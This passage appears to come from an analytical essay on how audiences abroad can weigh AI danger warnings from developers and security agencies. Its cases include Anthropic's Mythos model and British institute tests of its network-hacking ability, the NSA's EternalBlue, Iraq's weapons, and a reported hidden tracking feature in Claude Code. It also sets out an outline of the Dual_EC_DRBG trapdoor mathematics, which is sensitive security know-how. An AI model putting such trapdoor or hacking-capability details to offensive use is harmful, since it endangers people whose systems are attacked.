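In this example, an alarmist developer's warning is vague because it covers every level of danger from 0.3 to 1, while its reassurance is fairly precise. The opposite is true of a developer equally biased towards calm, which warns only when the danger is above 0.7. An audience should therefore take more notice of a warning from a company that usually plays down danger. But people abroad may not know which way a company leans, and Anthropic's two statements in June suggest that this can change within days.

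*Lecture 4*, a set of lecture notes by the MIT economist Alexander Wolitzky (2024), contains two further results. The first is that cheap talk conveys no information if the sender always wants the same response, as a company would if it wanted buyers to think every new model astonishing. The second is that there is always an equilibrium in which messages carry no information. A developer that nobody listens to has no reason to choose its words carefully, which in turn gives people no reason to listen. So a foreign public could go on disbelieving a developer even after the developer's interests have moved closer to the public's.

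A costly signal is an act whose consequences would deter a speaker who did not believe the claim. Spending a million dollars on advertisements about the dangers of AI would not be enough, because a cynical company would do the same if it expected more sales. Letting a sceptical outsider test the model is a better signal, because the test could humiliate the company if the claim is false but would do it little harm if the claim is true.

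Statements against interest work in a similar way. A textbook chapter in Rozenberg Quarterly describes a 1966 study by the psychologists Walster, Aronson and Abrahams in which a criminal was highly persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement. Listeners could see that he had nothing to gain. But the study measured only persuasion, and a speaker who seems to argue against his interest may have another interest that his audience has missed.

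The June order against Anthropic shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company's warning serves its own interests. According to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026), researchers at Amazon reportedly raised the concern about Fable 5's safeguards. The warning seemed to go against Amazon's interest as Anthropic's largest investor, but it could have served Amazon's interest as a developer of competing models. A reader in Europe would struggle to say which interest was greater.

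### How far a warning should move a listener

An example with invented numbers shows how much difference a motive makes. Suppose that one in ten new models has some dangerous ability, so a listener starts by assuming a 10% chance that the next model is dangerous. A developer warns with probability 0.9 if its model is dangerous and 0.6 if it is not. It may issue the unwarranted warnings for publicity, or because its staff are sincerely too cautious. An outside body that runs its own tests warns with probability 0.8 if the model is dangerous and 0.1 if it is not.

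| Out of 1,000 models | Developer warns about | Outside body warns about |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dangerous ones | 90 | 80 |
| 900 others | 540 | 90 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 90 ÷ 630 = 14% | 80 ÷ 170 = 47% |

The likelihood ratio is how much more likely a source is to make a statement if it is true than if it is false. It is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5 for the developer and 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8 for the outside body. To update a belief, a listener multiplies the odds by this ratio. A listener who starts at a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9. The developer's warning raises them to 1.5 to 9, or about 14%, and the outside body's warning raises them to 8 to 9, or about 47%.

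The developer is better than the outside body at catching real dangers, missing one in ten while the outside body misses two. Its warnings are weak evidence only because it gives so many false ones. Because it misses so few dangers, its silence is good evidence that a model is safe. It stays quiet about 10 dangerous models and 360 others, so if it gives no warning, the chance of danger falls from 10% to under 3%.

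When both warn, multiplying the two ratios is correct only if the warnings are independent, meaning that for any given model, dangerous or not, one's mistakes are no guide to the other's. The combined ratio is then 12, which raises the chance of danger to 57%. If the outside body relies on the developer's data, whatever misled the developer is likely to mislead the outside body as well. The second ratio must then compare how probable the outside body's warning is if the model is dangerous and if it is not, *given that the developer has already warned*. Suppose the outside body only reads the developer's test results, and after a developer's warning it agrees with probability 0.9 if the model is dangerous and 0.75 if it is not. Its ratio is then only 1.2, the combined ratio is 1.8, and the chance of danger rises to about 17%. If the outside body were equally likely to agree in either case,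 its ratio would be 1 and its agreement would not change the estimate.

Newspapers abroad can unintentionally make a company's warning look independently confirmed by repeating it. Ten articles about one announcement are no stronger evidence than the announcement itself if no reporter has tested the model or spoken to anyone who has.

Nobody knows these probabilities for a real company, but a listener can estimate them roughly by asking what the company would have said if the model had been harmless and checking how its earlier warnings turned out.

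### GPT-2 and the extinction statement

OpenAI gave one of the first such warnings in February 2019. It announced GPT-2, a model that could write a plausible page of text, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released four versions of increasing size over nine months. When it released the largest in November, it wrote that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

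OpenAI's 2019 warning about GPT-2 counts as a mild false alarm. OpenAI had expressed a worry rather than a firm prediction, and delaying the model's release might have prevented some misuse. But two recent Brown University graduates published a comparable model that August, and no visible wave of abuse followed, which weakens the case that the delay helped. The episode is less useful for judging later warnings, because OpenAI based this one on what people might do with the model's text and had hardly any experience to go on.

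OpenAI also gave up little revenue by delaying GPT-2's release, because it had no product built on the model. It gained worldwide publicity in the year when it set up a profit-making arm and Microsoft invested a billion dollars in it. Nobody has shown that the warning helped to bring in the money. But an organisation that only wanted attention could easily have done the same, so withholding the model gave outsiders little evidence of how dangerous it was.

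The one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023 required even less of its signatories, who did not have to commit to stop, delay or pay for anything. It called for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, engineers and researchers signed it, according to The Nation. Altman was among them, though he had recently threatened to pull OpenAI out of the EU if it went ahead with regulation.

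Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. The list of signatories only partly supports this. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field who signed, had stayed in academia and had no model to sell. Microsoft's leaders also differed with each other. Its chief technology officer signed, while its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he was not at all worried about AI reaching human level.

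Bengio's signature on the one-sentence 2023 statement about extinction risk from AI is better evidence than Altman's because a profit motive is less likely to explain it, though Bengio could still be mistaken. The more than 350 signatures do not amount to 350 independent pieces of evidence, since many of the signatories had read the same papers and worked in the same few laboratories. The statement gives no probability or date, so people who put the chance of extinction at 1% and people who thought it nearly certain could both sign in good conscience. It is strong evidence that many experts took the risk seriously in 2023, but weak evidence of how large the risk was.

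### Claude Mythos Preview

The warning about Mythos was much more specific. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave the model only to selected partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before others had similar tools. Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. He is an independent software developer, so his agreement carries some weight, but he wrote on the day of the announcement and was mostly judging Anthropic's account.

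In June, Anthropic said that its first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The announcement omits three figures that a security manager abroad would want: how many of the model's reports were false alarms, how many of the flaws an older model or an ordinary scanning tool would have found, and how many an attacker could have used. The false-alarm rate matters most. Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck had become verifying, disclosing and repairing the flaws, which suggests that people were struggling to keep up with the reports. The announcement also promoted Claude Security, a product that scans software for flaws, so it was both a warning and an advertisement.

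Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In one kind, a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded in 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The other was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, also Anthropic's, averaged 16.

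Mythos failed to complete a second simulation, of an attack on industrial equipment. The simulated networks had no staff defending them, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in May the institute tested a newer version, which completed the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten. With so few attempts, chance could explain the rise from three to six on the first simulation. The results show that Mythos can carry out such attacks, but not how reliably.

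The institute's tests are much better evidence than the announcement, because the institute designed them and ran the model itself. It depended on Anthropic to supply the model, but a company cannot easily fake the ability to take over a network that someone else has built. The tests support Anthropic's general claim that Mythos was unusually good at hacking, but not the figure of 10,000 flaws, which the institute did not examine. A hospital in Manila with old software and no security staff had good reason to act on the findings. A bank with a large security team had less reason to be alarmed, though still enough to hurry its repairs.

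### How governments without access responded

Most other governments could not run such tests. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* summarises Politico's April interviews with officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only the German agency, the BSI, confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic. It had learned something from those talks about how the model worked, but had not been able to test it. The EU's law was little help at first. Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft it, told Politico that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not put the model on the market.

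In May, several European Commission officials flew to San Francisco to press Anthropic for access to its model, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic said it needed clearance from Washington before giving foreign governments access, and Washington had reportedly blocked some of its earlier attempts to include more organisations. LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, reported that OpenAI was offering the Commission its latest model while Anthropic's remained unavailable. Giving testers access is usually a safeguard, but here it also helped OpenAI compete.

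Anthropic widened its programme on 2 June to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The American order followed ten days later and covered even Anthropic's foreign staff. The company could not distinguish its customers by nationality, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. According to The Next Web, the British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". The Commission opened talks with the White House, and French leaders called for more support for the French AI developer Mistral. Fortune placed this in the context of earlier European moves away from American technology, such as the replacement of Microsoft products in public offices in Germany, France and the Netherlands.

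ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had probably never had access to Claude Mythos when The Next Web listed it among the bodies that lost access in June. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) quotes the Commission's statement on 1 July that Anthropic's invitation to ENISA had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access". ENISA got access only in September, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) confirmed that ENISA had begun testing Mythos 5. Version 5.1 existed by then, but according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026), ENISA could not use it.

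These governments could have been eager for access without believing the warning. An agency might want the model to check a claim it doubted, or because it feared that others would find the flaws in its systems first. The delay is also weak evidence that Anthropic was hiding something, because the US government controlled foreigners' access to the model from mid-June and had reportedly obstructed it before then. European officials who found Anthropic less credible because of the delay may have been blaming the company for a decision that others made.

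### Which acts of 2026 were costly enough to count

Withholding Mythos from general sale in April probably cost Anthropic some revenue, and it would have had less reason to do so if it thought the model harmless. But Anthropic may also have wanted the publicity the restriction brought, or lacked the computing power to serve more customers. Outsiders do not know how much money it gave up, so the delay is moderate evidence that its managers believed their warnings. It was still a bigger sacrifice than OpenAI made by delaying the full release of GPT-2, because by 2026 Anthropic had a large business selling its models.

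Anthropic's decision to let the AI Security Institute test Mythos was more informative. If the model had performed no better than its predecessors, the institute, a government body, would have published that within days of the announcement. Anthropic has also let METR, an American evaluator, review its risk reports, and a company that knew its claims were empty would have avoided both kinds of outside review.

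Anthropic described a smaller sacrifice in its statement of 12 June. It had begun keeping customers' data for 30 days to detect attempts to get round Fable 5's safeguards, and it wrote that this policy had real costs for it with customers. Businesses with confidential data do tend to dislike such rules, and the policy brings little publicity, so it is harder to explain as marketing than a dramatic announcement. The policy is evidence that Anthropic took misuse seriously, but not that misuse would be catastrophic. Switching off the two models that day cost far more, but Anthropic was obeying an order, so the shutdown is not evidence of what it believed.

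Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. In a post that Serazio quotes, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it may kill everyone before 2030, and that this was not a marketing stunt. He left one of the most sought-after employers shortly before its shares went on sale, and nothing suggests that he did so to boost its sales. How much money he lost is unclear, because employees who leave often keep shares they have already earned. His resignation is good evidence that he meant what he said, and some evidence that others at Anthropic felt the same.

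A resignation is much weaker evidence that the person resigning is right. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, complains that Coxon gave few details and no evidence, and that journalists seldom asked for any. Jones, writing for the British campaign group Pull The Plug, says the same of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (work on making AI systems do what people intend) and put the chance that AI kills everyone within about ten years at 10%. Jones goes too far in treating the absence of public evidence as a sign of disinformation, since employees may be unable to disclose what they have seen. But people abroad cannot weigh evidence they have not seen. Coxon's resignation should make them want to question him in detail, but should not by itself lead them to adopt his estimate.

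Calls for binding law are harder to judge, because a company risks little by making one until a law is likely to pass. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic wrote that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law. It was objecting to such a block at the time, and it did not name a bill. A company gives stronger evidence when it supports a specific text that would restrict its own products, keeps supporting it as the vote approaches, and does not lobby in private for exemptions. The law would also have to burden the company at least as heavily as its smaller rivals, or the support could be an attempt to keep them out. When a developer lobbies them, legislators in Brussels or Brasília can check much of this themselves by comparing its public warnings with the amendments it requests.

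## Judging warnings from intelligence and security agencies

Intelligence agencies such as the US National Security Agency (NSA) and China's Ministry of State Security do not sell AI models, so the profit motive that weakens a developer's warning matters much less for theirs. People abroad have other reasons to doubt them, because an agency serves its own state and seldom reveals how it knows what it claims. Many agencies also break into foreign computers, so an agency may itself be using the kind of weakness it warns about.

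### Agencies that both exploit flaws and report them

The NSA found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and built a tool, EternalBlue, to exploit it. According to The Washington Post, the agency used the tool for more than five years before telling Microsoft, which fixed the flaw in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool the next month. In May, attackers whom the US and British governments later linked to North Korea used it to spread WannaCry, ransomware (software that locks a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment). WannaCry reached computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The NSA's secrecy about the flaw had helped it spy, but also contributed to the harm to patients in England.

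In January 2020 the NSA told Microsoft about a serious flaw in the way Windows checks digital certificates and let the company name the agency as the source. Independent researchers built working attacks within days, so nobody had to trust the NSA to know that the flaw was real. Outsiders still cannot tell how many other flaws the agency was keeping secret at the time.

The best reason to listen to intelligence and security agencies is that they learn things nobody else can. They intercept communications and compare attacks on many victims who would not speak to a journalist. In February 2024 American agencies described how Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they linked to the Chinese state, had broken into American infrastructure and in some cases stayed for at least five years. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) co-signed the warning. In August 2025 the NCSC and agencies from 12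 other countries named three Chinese technology companies and accused them of serving Chinese intelligence. Such advisories usually describe the intruders' methods in enough detail for a network manager in Chile to search her own records for signs of the same methods.

A warning signed by thirteen allied agencies may rest on a single intercept, because allies share intelligence. An agency's signature is stronger evidence if the agency found the intruders in its own country's networks.

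Agencies also choose which secrets to publish. American agencies regularly expose Chinese hackers, and have little reason to expose American ones. Someone who read only their advisories could get a false idea of which countries hack others, even if every advisory were accurate.

### Iraq's weapons

On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, told the UN Security Council that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. He played intercepted conversations, showed satellite photographs and described mobile laboratories for making germ weapons. He called all this "facts and conclusions based on solid intelligence". The US and its allies invaded on 20 March. The Iraq Survey Group, which the CIA oversaw, then searched the country and reported in 2004 that it had found no stockpiles and that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

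The story of the laboratories came mainly from an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball. German intelligence officers had doubts about him and would not let the Americans question him. He admitted in 2011 that he had made it up. A US presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. It found no sign that politicians had pressed analysts to change their conclusions, though it had no mandate to examine how politicians then used those conclusions. The US Senate's intelligence committee found in 2004 that officials had removed phrases such as "we judge" when they turned the secret assessment into a public paper, so the public read a more confident version than the government did.

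People abroad had a better source in the UN inspectors, who had been visiting Iraqi sites since November 2002. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme and that documents describing a uranium purchase from Niger were not authentic. People in Mexico or Cameroon, both then on the Council, could not judge Powell's intercepts, but they could give more weight to the inspectors, who had seen the sites themselves.

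The false claims about Iraq's weapons damaged American and British credibility. When the Pew Research Center polled nine countries in early 2004, 31% of Americans, 41% of Britons and large majorities in France and Germany thought American and British leaders had lied about the weapons. The commission's findings a year later suggested that the analysts, at least, had been sincere but badly wrong.

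Iraq also made it harder for governments to win support over later claims. In August 2013 British intelligence judged it highly likely that the Syrian government had attacked civilians with chemical weapons near Damascus, but Parliament voted against military action by 285 to 272. David Cameron, the prime minister, told members that Iraq had "well and truly poisoned" public opinion. Two weeks later, UN investigators confirmed the use of the nerve agent sarin, though they had no mandate to say who used it. Some members of parliament believed the intelligence but opposed air strikes, so disbelief does not fully explain the vote. In early 2022, some Europeans cited Iraq as a reason to doubt American and British warnings that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, but the warnings proved correct.

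### Snowden and the random-number standard

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing secret documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents showed that the agency collected phone and internet data on an enormous scale. In September, newspapers reported that the NSA was spending about $250 million a year on a programme that included secretly weakening commercial encryption products. They linked Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers, to this effort.

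Encryption needs random numbers that an eavesdropper cannot guess. The NSA promoted Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating them, and the US standards agency, NIST, approved it in 2006. It uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on a mathematical curve. Multiplying a point by a number gives another point on the curve, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the two points. The generator holds a secret number *s*. It calculates *sQ* and releases most of that point's horizontal coordinate as its "random" output. Then it calculates *sP* and takes its next secret number from the result.

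Now suppose that whoever chose the two points knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. That person can take one output, try the roughly 65,000 possibilities for the missing part, and so recover *sQ*. Multiplying by *d* gives

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*,

which reveals the next secret number and with it everything the generator will produce afterwards.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, pointed this out in August 2007. Any competent mathematician in any country could confirm that the trapdoor was possible, but nobody outside the NSA could show that the agency held *d*, and the standard stayed in force. After the Snowden reports of September 2013, NIST advised people to stop using the method, then withdrew it in 2014. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its products.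 RSA denied knowingly weakening anything.

The design also helped other intruders. The network company Juniper used Dual_EC_DRBG in its firewalls with its own value of *Q*. In 2015 Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code. Outside researchers found that someone had replaced Juniper's *Q* years earlier, which would have let the intruder read customers' encrypted traffic.

The episode made even allies wary. The NSA later proposed two new encryption methods, Simon and Speck, as international standards. Reuters reported in 2017 that experts from countries including Germany, Japan and Israel feared the agency was promoting them because it knew how to break them. The international standards body rejected both in 2018. Nobody had published a practical attack on the full versions, so the experts may have turned down sound methods because of who had designed them. But they had little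 choice, since they could not prove that the methods had no trapdoor. The same history gives other countries reason to doubt the NSA's encryption warning of December 2026.

In Pew's surveys, the share of Germans who thought the US government respected its own people's personal freedoms fell from 81% in 2013 to 58% in 2014, while Germans' overall opinion of the US hardly changed. People can lower their trust in a country on one matter and keep it on others, as Onora O'Neill recommends.

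### The CIA's sham vaccination campaign

In 2011 the CIA recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign in Abbottabad. The agency hoped to collect DNA from children in the house where it suspected Osama bin Laden was living. American forces killed bin Laden there in May, and The Guardian revealed the ruse in July. The Pakistani Taliban used the news to argue that vaccinators were spies. Gunmen killed several polio workers in December 2012, and reported polio cases in Pakistan rose from 58 in 2012 to 306 in 2014.

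These events suggest that the ruse did harm, but don't prove it. Taliban commanders had also banned vaccination in protest at American drone strikes, and Pakistan had suffered severe floods in 2010 and 2011. A father who told a reporter he had refused the polio drops because of the CIA might have refused them anyway.

The economists Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann tried to isolate the effect in *In Vaccines We Trust?* (2022). They compared children who reached vaccination age before July 2011 with children who reached it afterwards, in districts where Islamist parties had more or less electoral support. They expected the Taliban's message to persuade more parents where that support was stronger. Their method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in one group of districts from the change in the other, which removes the effect of anything that lowered vaccination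 equally in both. With invented numbers, if vaccination fell from 60% to 45% in high-support districts and from 70% to 65% in low-support ones, the estimated effect would be a fall of 15 − 5 = 10 percentage points.

Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann found that vaccination rates fell by 12 to 20% for each standard deviation (a typical distance between a district and the average) of additional support for Islamist parties. An anecdote cannot give such a figure because it does not estimate what parents would have done without the CIA's campaign. The estimate depends on the assumption that vaccination would otherwise have followed the same trend in districts with high and low support for these parties. If fighting closed more clinics in the high-support districts that summer, the estimate would wrongly include the effect of those closures. The figure also combines the effect of the news itself with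 that of the Taliban's use of it. Because it measures how much further vaccination fell in some districts than in others, it does not give the total number of children who missed a vaccine.

Health workers lost credibility, though almost none of them had anything to do with the CIA. In 2014 the White House announced that the CIA would no longer use vaccination programmes as cover. An intelligence agency that used an AI safety inspection or a notice about a software flaw as cover for spying would similarly risk discrediting the engineers who send honest notices.

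### The American advisory on copied models

On 8 September 2026 three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused Chinese companies of copying American AI models by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It lists the American models that several of these companies allegedly drew on, and describes how the companies hid their requests behind resellers and shared subscriptions. The agencies also judge that the Chinese government was likely aware of the distillation.

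Distillation is an ordinary technique. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a US Senate committee in April that Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models this way and that academics distil companies' models for research. The agencies acknowledge that the technique is legitimate but object to its scale and to the evasion of American companies' rules.

A reader without access to secrets can check some of the details. The agencies write that DeepSeek used certain American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But two of the models they list came out after that period: OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. DeepSeek had already released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have been thinking of later versions of V3 and given the wrong period. The mistake doesn't refute the accusation, but it shows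 that nobody checked the dates carefully, which is a reason to want evidence for the claims that outsiders cannot check.

Much of that evidence would be in the American companies' own records. Anthropic had already alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Fox News. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes a White House memo from April that made much the same accusation. All three accusations may be based on the same company logs. The agencies could have their own intelligence on what Beijing knew, but their summary of the case doesn't show any.

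The agencies openly serve American interests. They warn of a threat to "U.S. technological leadership", which doesn't concern an Indonesian firm that likes cheap Chinese models. They also advise American companies to "subtly alter responses" to users they suspect of copying their models. An honest customer in Jakarta who sends many requests through a reseller might wonder whether he is getting altered answers too.

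In its version, Anthropic argued that models made by large-scale distillation are unlikely to keep the safeguards of the originals, a claim that matters more to third countries. A laboratory in Jakarta can test the safeguards of any model that is free to download, such as DeepSeek's R1-0528, regardless of who is right about how it was trained.

Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, responded the next day. She had not read the reports but attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. Stan (2026) points out in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the ministry did not address the allegations against any company. The ministry would probably have denied the accusation whether it was true or false,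 so the denial is very weak evidence either way.

### Britain's forecast and Beijing's reply

On 3 November 2026 the NCSC, which is part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, published a forecast of AI-assisted attacks. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), the agency thought a ransomware attack using AI-powered malware was "highly likely" to hit critical infrastructure by 2028. An Associated Press report on ABC News, *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026), used "likely" for AI attacks in general. The difference matters because British intelligence analysts use "likely" or "probable" to mean a 55 to 75% chance, and "highly likely" to mean 80 to 90%. Anyone using the forecast for planning should check the agency's own wording.

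News reports also combined separate claims about ransomware and China. Ransomware is mostly the work of criminals. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, separately said that China very probably intends to use AI against British infrastructure and is the country best placed to do so. A ransomware attack in 2027 would fulfil the ransomware forecast without supporting his claim about China.

The published evidence is thin. In *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, the NCSC says it combines classified intelligence with industry, academic and public sources, so readers cannot trace every judgement to its basis. Horne has linked hostile states to 200 attacks on British infrastructure in the first five months of the year, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*. Outsiders have no list of those attacks and cannot tell how serious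 an incident had to be to count.

Official statements sometimes repeat a company's figures, which lends the figures authority without verifying them. At an earlier event, the British minister Dan Jarvis cited the thousands of software flaws that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had found. The Record noted that the government's AI Security Institute was more measured about the model.

The NCSC has published forecasts before, so its record can be checked. In January 2024 it wrote that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years, mainly by improving existing methods. In a later assessment, covering the period to 2027, it predicted more frequent and more intense intrusions. Both forecasts are hard to score because attacks might well have increased without AI. The new forecast is easier to score because it names an event and a deadline, but one result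 will be weak evidence of the agency's accuracy. An attack is only 1.3 times as probable under an estimate of 85% as under one of 65%.

The agency has an interest in raising alarm, because a frightened government may give GCHQ more money and wider powers. But Horne blamed British organisations for decades of cheap technology instead of making AI sound uncanny, and the report predicted that attackers would mostly use AI to speed up familiar methods. That prediction may even be too cautious. A week earlier, companies and governments had rushed to fix two new critical flaws, found with AI's help, in a programming language that about 70% of websites depend on.

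The NCSC advises keeping devices up to date, limiting who has administrator access and backing up important files. The managers of a water company in Ghana can follow this advice cheaply without deciding whether Horne is right about China. It would help protect the company against criminals as well as any government.

Mao Ning accused Britain of smearing China "without evidence" and repackaging an old accusation to hold back Chinese AI, according to *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (Global Times, 2026). She was right that the public had seen little evidence, but intelligence agencies normally publish little, and that does not make the claim false. *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat* (Guo and Li, 2026) quotes a fuller response from Xiao Xinguang of Antiy, a Chinese cybersecurity company, who argued that Western countries were the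 ones turning AI into a weapon and wanted to stop others from building defences.

The article supports this with a Financial Times report that Anthropic had placed engineers inside the NSA to help the agency use Mythos for offensive operations. If the report is accurate, people abroad have good reason to watch what Western agencies do with AI. But it does not count against Horne's claim about China. If anything, China has a stronger motive to do the same when a rival has Mythos.

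### China's warnings about Claude and GPT

Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published a warning on 13 September 2026 in the journal of the country's internet regulator. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports that he named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber. In his view, they marked a point at which AI was making it much easier to find software flaws and write malware, which put Chinese infrastructure at serious risk. He gave no example of an attack.

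The technical half of this warning is easy to believe, because the British institute's tests had already shown that Mythos could take over simulated networks. Chen's agreement adds little to those tests, since he may have been relying on them or on Anthropic's announcement. His article contains nothing to help a reader in a third country judge whether anyone has used the models against China. His interest is also plain from his list of six AI risks, which begins with effects on political security. In China that means above all the security of Communist Party rule, which it is the ministry's job to protect.

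A warning about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, was far easier to check. It came from a different body, the National Vulnerability Database, which belongs to China's industry ministry. On 8 July 2026 the database announced that versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 contained a "backdoor" that could send sensitive information to a remote server without the user's consent. *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026), published by ChinaTechNews.com, reports that this information included users' locations and identity-related identifiers, and that specialist technology media had raised the matter a week earlier.

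By then Anthropic had admitted the main fact. Chow (2026), in *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code 'backdoor' risks*, reports that the company had confirmed hiding code in the tool to track users' locations so that it could catch people distilling its models. An admission from the accused is about the best evidence a distant reader can hope for. A programmer in Vietnam could go further by installing one of the listed versions and recording what it sent. The word "backdoor" is more doubtful, because it usually means a hidden way into a system, and Anthropic had admitted only to a hidden way of reporting where users were.

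China had commercial reasons to publicise the problem. In June Anthropic had accused Alibaba of trying to copy its models, and Alibaba had told its staff to stop using Anthropic's tools from 10 July. *China and the US now warn against each other's AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, in the same week, two committees of the US House of Representatives were investigating American firms that build on Chinese models. But the database's advice was to uninstall the affected versions or upgrade to a clean one, and officials who only wanted to drive out an American product would hardly have recommended its latest release. Anthropic replied that people in China were not supposed to be using Claude Code, which did not address whether it should have hidden the tracking from anyone.

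Chinese and American security agencies have unintentionally supported each other's claims. On 8 June, China's Ministry of State Security warned about relay services, the intermediaries through which Chinese developers reach Claude and GPT. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports the ministry's concern that some operators might leak or sell users' data. Three months later, the American agencies described much the same grey market as a channel for copying. The two governments had different worries, data leaving China and capabilities leaving America, and they are unlikely to have colluded or shared a mistake. A reader in Vietnam can therefore be fairly confident that the market is real and large.

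None of the official replies shows what the public in any country believes. Mao spoke for her government, and Xiao works for a company that sells cyber defences. Pew's 2025 survey did not cover China, so it cannot show whether Chinese people agree with them. The polls after Iraq and Snowden and the vaccination records from Pakistan are better evidence of how people react, because they record what ordinary people thought or did. Nobody has yet published comparable evidence on the warnings of 2026.

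### Securitization

In 1998, the scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described how political issues become matters of security, a process they called securitization. Someone with authority presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something valued, such as the nation, and asks an audience to accept exceptional measures against it. Those measures might include secrecy or setting normal rules aside. Securitization succeeds when the audience accepts the framing, whether the threat is real or imaginary.

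*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) examines 25 American texts on AI from government bodies, technical organisations and the press. Some government texts followed what the paper calls a threat logic, naming an adversary and calling for urgent action. Others followed a risk logic, addressing possible harms through monitoring and regulation. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mostly used the language of risk. Technical organisations tended to describe a danger to humanity as a whole. The paper concludes that managing risks leads to more lasting cooperation than naming enemies. This is plausible but untested, because the sample is small and entirely American, and counting themes in texts cannot show how any audience responded.

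Their distinction helps explain why the American advisory on distillation is unpersuasive abroad. An audience has to value the thing under threat, and people in Brazil do not worry much about American technological leadership. Horne's advice to install updates is more useful to them because it protects their own hospitals and power stations. A reader can separate the two parts of such a warning by deleting the adversary's name and seeing what is left. Horne's advice would still be sound if he had never mentioned China, but without the Chinese companies, the distillation advisory is mostly a guide to help American firms protect their products.

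The US order of June 2026 that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models was an exceptional measure in this sense. It stopped people abroad from testing the models that Washington considered dangerous, which made it harder for them to check whether the concern was justified.

### Whether security framing weakens safety standards

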